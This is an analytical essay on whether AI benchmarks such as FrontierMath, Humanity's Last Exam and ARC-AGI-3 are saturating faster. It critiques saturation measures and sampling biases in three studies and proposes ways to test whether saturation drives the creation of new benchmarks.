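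None of these estimates compares older benchmarks with newer ones, and complaints about saturation are not new. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli of the AI Index said most of the benchmarks her colleagues had examined were reaching their limits. On ImageNet, for example, the best accuracy was 91 percent in 2021 and improved by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. GLUE lasted little more than a year, so some benchmarks were already wearing out quickly in 2019.

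### Two recent cases

Humanity's Last Exam is a broad test of expert knowledge. When Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it, the best model scored 8 percent. By November 2026, the best score listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* was 74.2 percent.

Claude Fable 5.2 had tools, which can raise scores. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent with web search, code execution and other aids, according to a web page of test notes titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Safety restrictions can also affect scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes an independent test in which Claude Fable 5 refused 9 percent of the questions and scored 53 percent. But none of these differences is nearly large enough to explain a rise of 66 points.

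Humanity's Last Exam isn't saturated yet. The other models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 57.2 and 67.7 percent, so the test still separates them clearly.

Scores rose further on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The best score was 2 percent until OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24 percent, and it reached 40.7 percent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. By September 2026 it was 94 percent, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

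But in June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. All models' scores rose while their ranking stayed similar, according to a company blog, Digital Applied (2026). This suggests that models had been losing points for correct answers, so part of the rise from 40.7 to 94 percent probably came from corrections to the test. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which makes its models' scores harder to compare with those of its competitors.

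Test conditions can determine whether a benchmark looks saturated. In ARC-AGI-3, AI systems must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and at its launch every leading model tested scored below 1 percent. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that OpenAI's model scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup but 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own software for managing its memory. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI uses the higher figure and calls the benchmark saturated.

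### A measure of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure saturation. They studied 60 text-only benchmarks for language models, between 1 and 114 months old, and gave each one a saturation index S based on its five best scores:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

S = e^(−R²)

The standard error estimates how much the difference between two scores could vary by chance. If the top five models' scores are close together relative to the standard error, R is near 0 and S is near 1. If they are far apart, S is near 0. Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark as saturated when S is at least 0.7.

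For two scores p and q, written as fractions, they calculate the standard error as:

standard error = √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / effective size)

The effective size is normally the number of questions, but they use its square root instead. Suppose the best model scores 92 percent on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90 percent. The effective size is then 100, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points, R is about 0.49 and S is about 0.78, and the benchmark counts as saturated. If the effective size were the full 10,000, the standard error would be 0.4 points, R would be about 4.9 and S would be almost zero, meaning that the benchmark separates the top models very well.

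Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. They argue that using the full number would make the largest tests look unsaturated mainly because of their size. This argument has some merit because more questions don't remove errors from bad answer keys or differences in how people run the test, but the square root is a compromise and doesn't estimate those errors.

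They also tested how much their choices affected the results. The ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated stayed similar under every alternative they tried, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The five saturation levels they sorted benchmarks into were much less stable. Only 18.3 percent of benchmarks stayed at the same level when they used the full number of questions, 23.3 percent when they ignored test size, and 48.3 percent when they used the top three models instead of the top five.

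Akhtar and colleagues defend their default on the grounds that the order is stable and most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring level. This is a good defence for comparing types of benchmarks, but a weaker one for counting saturated benchmarks, because the count depends on the cutoff. Using the full number of questions can only lower S, so the number of saturated benchmarks could fall but not rise.

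### How many benchmarks are saturated?

By the default measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9. Some of these may only be stagnating, since the index doesn't measure whether scores are near the ceiling. A benchmark on which five models all score about 30 percent would also have a high index.

Older benchmarks were saturated slightly more often, with 54.5 percent of those more than 60 months old saturated, compared with 42.9 percent of those released in the previous 24 months. The difference was not statistically significant. If the 54.5 percent were 6 benchmarks out of 11 or 12 out of 22, for instance, one to three benchmarks would account for the whole gap.

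Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless treat age as important, because age and test size were the most consistent predictors when they analysed all the benchmarks' properties together. The result for size is partly due to how the index is calculated, since it gives larger tests a smaller standard error.

Neither keeping the test questions private nor asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice clearly affected saturation, though only four of the benchmarks were private. English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Benchmarks written or selected by experts resisted saturation better than others of a similar age.

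*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) uses a simpler rule, counting a benchmark as saturated once any model scores at least 80 percent. Of the 52 reasoning benchmarks it covers that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used, 27 had reached that mark. Among the 25 that had not, 15 were from 2025, 8 were from 2024 and 2 were older.

They conclude that models had already passed nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025, but their own numbers don't support that. Ten of the benchmarks below 80 percent came out before 2025, so even if all 27 others did too, models had passed only 27 of 37, or 73 percent.

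The 80 percent rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure whether a benchmark still separates the best models. A benchmark on which the top three models score 81, 88 and 95 percent would count as saturated, although the differences between them could be large and reliable. The rule would also miss saturation on a flawed test where no model can score above 75 percent, even if the best models had all reached that limit.

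Ott and colleagues instead looked at how record scores changed over time. They used a neural network to group 1,079 progress curves from 654 benchmarks by shape. In 460 cases the record rose fairly steadily, in 378 it rose early and then flattened, and in 241 it stayed flat for a long time before jumping.

About 35 percent of the curves looked like saturation or stagnation. However, Ott and colleagues included only curves with at least five record scores over at least a year, which leaves out any benchmark that models solved in six months. They also appear to have scaled the curves to the same height and length before comparing them. A record that stopped at 60 percent would then look like one that stopped at 99 percent, and a benchmark that flattened after one year could look like one that flattened after five.

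### Why this doesn't show that lifespans are shrinking

All three studies contain useful evidence about whether benchmarks are saturated, but measuring a trend in their lifespans requires knowing when each one saturated. Akhtar and colleagues checked only whether benchmarks of different ages were saturated at one point in time. Two different histories can produce the same result, as in this invented example.

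| Release year | If every benchmark lasts four years | If lifespans are shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Saturates in 2024 | Saturates in 2026, after six years |
| 2022 | Saturates in 2026 | Saturates in 2026, after four years |
| 2024 | Saturates in 2028 | Saturates in 2027, after three years |

In both columns, the benchmarks from 2020 and 2022 are saturated at the end of 2026, and the one from 2024 is not. Someone who saw only the data from that date couldn't tell the two histories apart.

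Recording saturation dates would help, but averaging the lifespans of saturated benchmarks could still be misleading because it leaves out those that haven't saturated yet, a problem statisticians call censoring. Suppose half of each year's benchmarks last one year and the other half last five. By the end of 2026, all the benchmarks from 2019 have saturated, with an average lifespan of three years. Only the short-lived benchmarks from 2025 have saturated, so their average is one year. Lifespans seem to have fallen by two thirds, even though they haven't changed.

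A fairer comparison would measure benchmarks from every release year at the same age, such as by the share that saturated within 24 months. Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9 percent of benchmarks under 24 months old were already saturated, which gives a rough figure for recent ones. Some were only a few months old, so the share that saturates by 24 months may well be higher. There doesn't appear to be a matching figure for older benchmarks, such as those from 2018.

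Relying on famous benchmarks creates another bias. People still talk about ImageNet partly because it was useful for so long, while many short-lived benchmarks from the same period are forgotten. New benchmarks get attention before anyone knows how long they will last. Comparing today's best-known benchmarks with the old ones people remember therefore tends to exaggerate any decline in lifespans.

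The sample used by Akhtar and colleagues probably has the opposite problem. They took a benchmark from developers' reports only if it appeared in at least five reports, and Deveci and Ataman found that companies tend to drop a benchmark once their models do well on it. The sample would therefore be more likely to miss older benchmarks that saturated early, which could make old benchmarks look more durable than they were.

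A benchmark's lifespan also depends on how hard its makers make it. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI said in the May podcast that models had solved many of the early tasks for MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, before its release. If researchers keep making tests harder, lifespans could stay the same even if AI improves faster.

### Does saturation lead to new benchmarks?

Deveci (2026), in a blog post also titled *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, argues that rapid saturation forces researchers into a continuous cycle in which models solve a benchmark, researchers build a harder one, and models solve that too.

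High scores on existing benchmarks have clearly led to new ones. Phan and colleagues built Humanity's Last Exam because models were scoring above 90 percent on MMLU. MMLU-Pro, from 2024, was also a response to high MMLU scores. It has harder questions and up to ten answer choices instead of four. SuperGLUE replaced GLUE for much the same reason.

Researchers sometimes build a replacement before the old test saturates. When the best score on FrontierMath was still 50 percent, Epoch AI expected it to saturate within a year or two, according to Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. Epoch AI therefore created FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of questions that mathematicians haven't answered.

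Epoch AI announced Open Problems in January 2026 and another collection, FrontierMath Erdős, that September, according to its *AI in math*. FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, Epoch AI reports.

These cases show that saturation leads to some new benchmarks, but not that it explains most of them or the growth in their number. AI research has expanded greatly, and more researchers would probably produce more benchmarks even if the old ones never saturated. Researchers also have more reason to make benchmarks now that they can publish them in new venues, such as the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track.

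People also make new benchmarks because AI systems can do more than before. Nobody needed a test of how well a chatbot operates a computer until chatbots could attempt it. Burnham argues that as models become more capable, there is more to find out about them with benchmarks, and Adamczewski expects people to keep making benchmarks as long as they want to compare models.

The benchmarks that large companies use fit this explanation fairly well. Deveci and Ataman found that after 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google adopted many more tests of programming, mathematics, general knowledge, images and tool use. The companies adopted no new tests of reading comprehension or common sense, even though models had already passed most of the old ones, which suggests that saturation alone does not bring in replacements. Programming tests multiplied while many of them were still hard.

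However, this evidence shows which tests companies chose, not how many tests researchers made. Deveci and Ataman mention other tests of reading and common sense that the three companies never used. The companies may care more about programming because they can sell it.

The drop in new language benchmarks in 2020 also counts against the simplest version of the argument. Ott and colleagues found that many language benchmarks had no new record scores from 2019 onwards, so we might have expected a wave of replacements. But a single year is weak evidence, particularly as a good replacement can take more than a year to build.

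Saturation could even reduce the number of new benchmarks by making them slower and more expensive to build. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham argues that short, text-only questions with easily checked answers no longer work for tests that human experts can pass. Burnham suggests using images, longer tasks, answers that need human judges, or problems that no person has solved, and expects most of these to take more time and money. AI tools may offset some of the extra work. Adamczewski guessed, with little confidence, that they had doubled the speed of building benchmarks.

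### What would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern of new benchmarks.

| Explanation | Where new benchmarks should increase |
|---|---|
| Older tests saturate | In each area, around the time its main tests saturate |
| The field grows | In most areas, roughly in step with the number of papers |
| New places to publish open | In many areas at once, soon after the opening |
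| AI gains new abilities | In areas that previously had few tests |

Researchers could test whether saturation leads to new benchmarks by choosing, say, 30 areas of AI and finding when the main benchmark in each became saturated. They would then measure how the share of papers introducing new benchmarks changed after that date, and compare it with the share in areas whose main benchmark was still useful. Using shares instead of totals would remove much of the effect of the field's growth.

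Progress in AI could still confound the results, because a much better model can saturate old tests and have new abilities to test at the same time. The researchers would need to separate direct replacements, which test the same ability at a harder level, from tests of something new. A rise only in direct replacements would be good evidence for the saturation explanation.

Researchers could also read the reasons benchmark papers give in their introductions. This would be easier, but claiming that existing tests are saturated is a convenient way to justify any new benchmark, so the stated reason may not be the main one.

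The 6,181 conference papers that Barres and colleagues identified make up about 9 percent of the papers searched. Sorting them by year and area would be a good start, because it would show whether that share was rising and whether the rise followed saturation. The collection starts in 2023, so a test of what happened after GLUE or ImageNet saturated would also need older papers.
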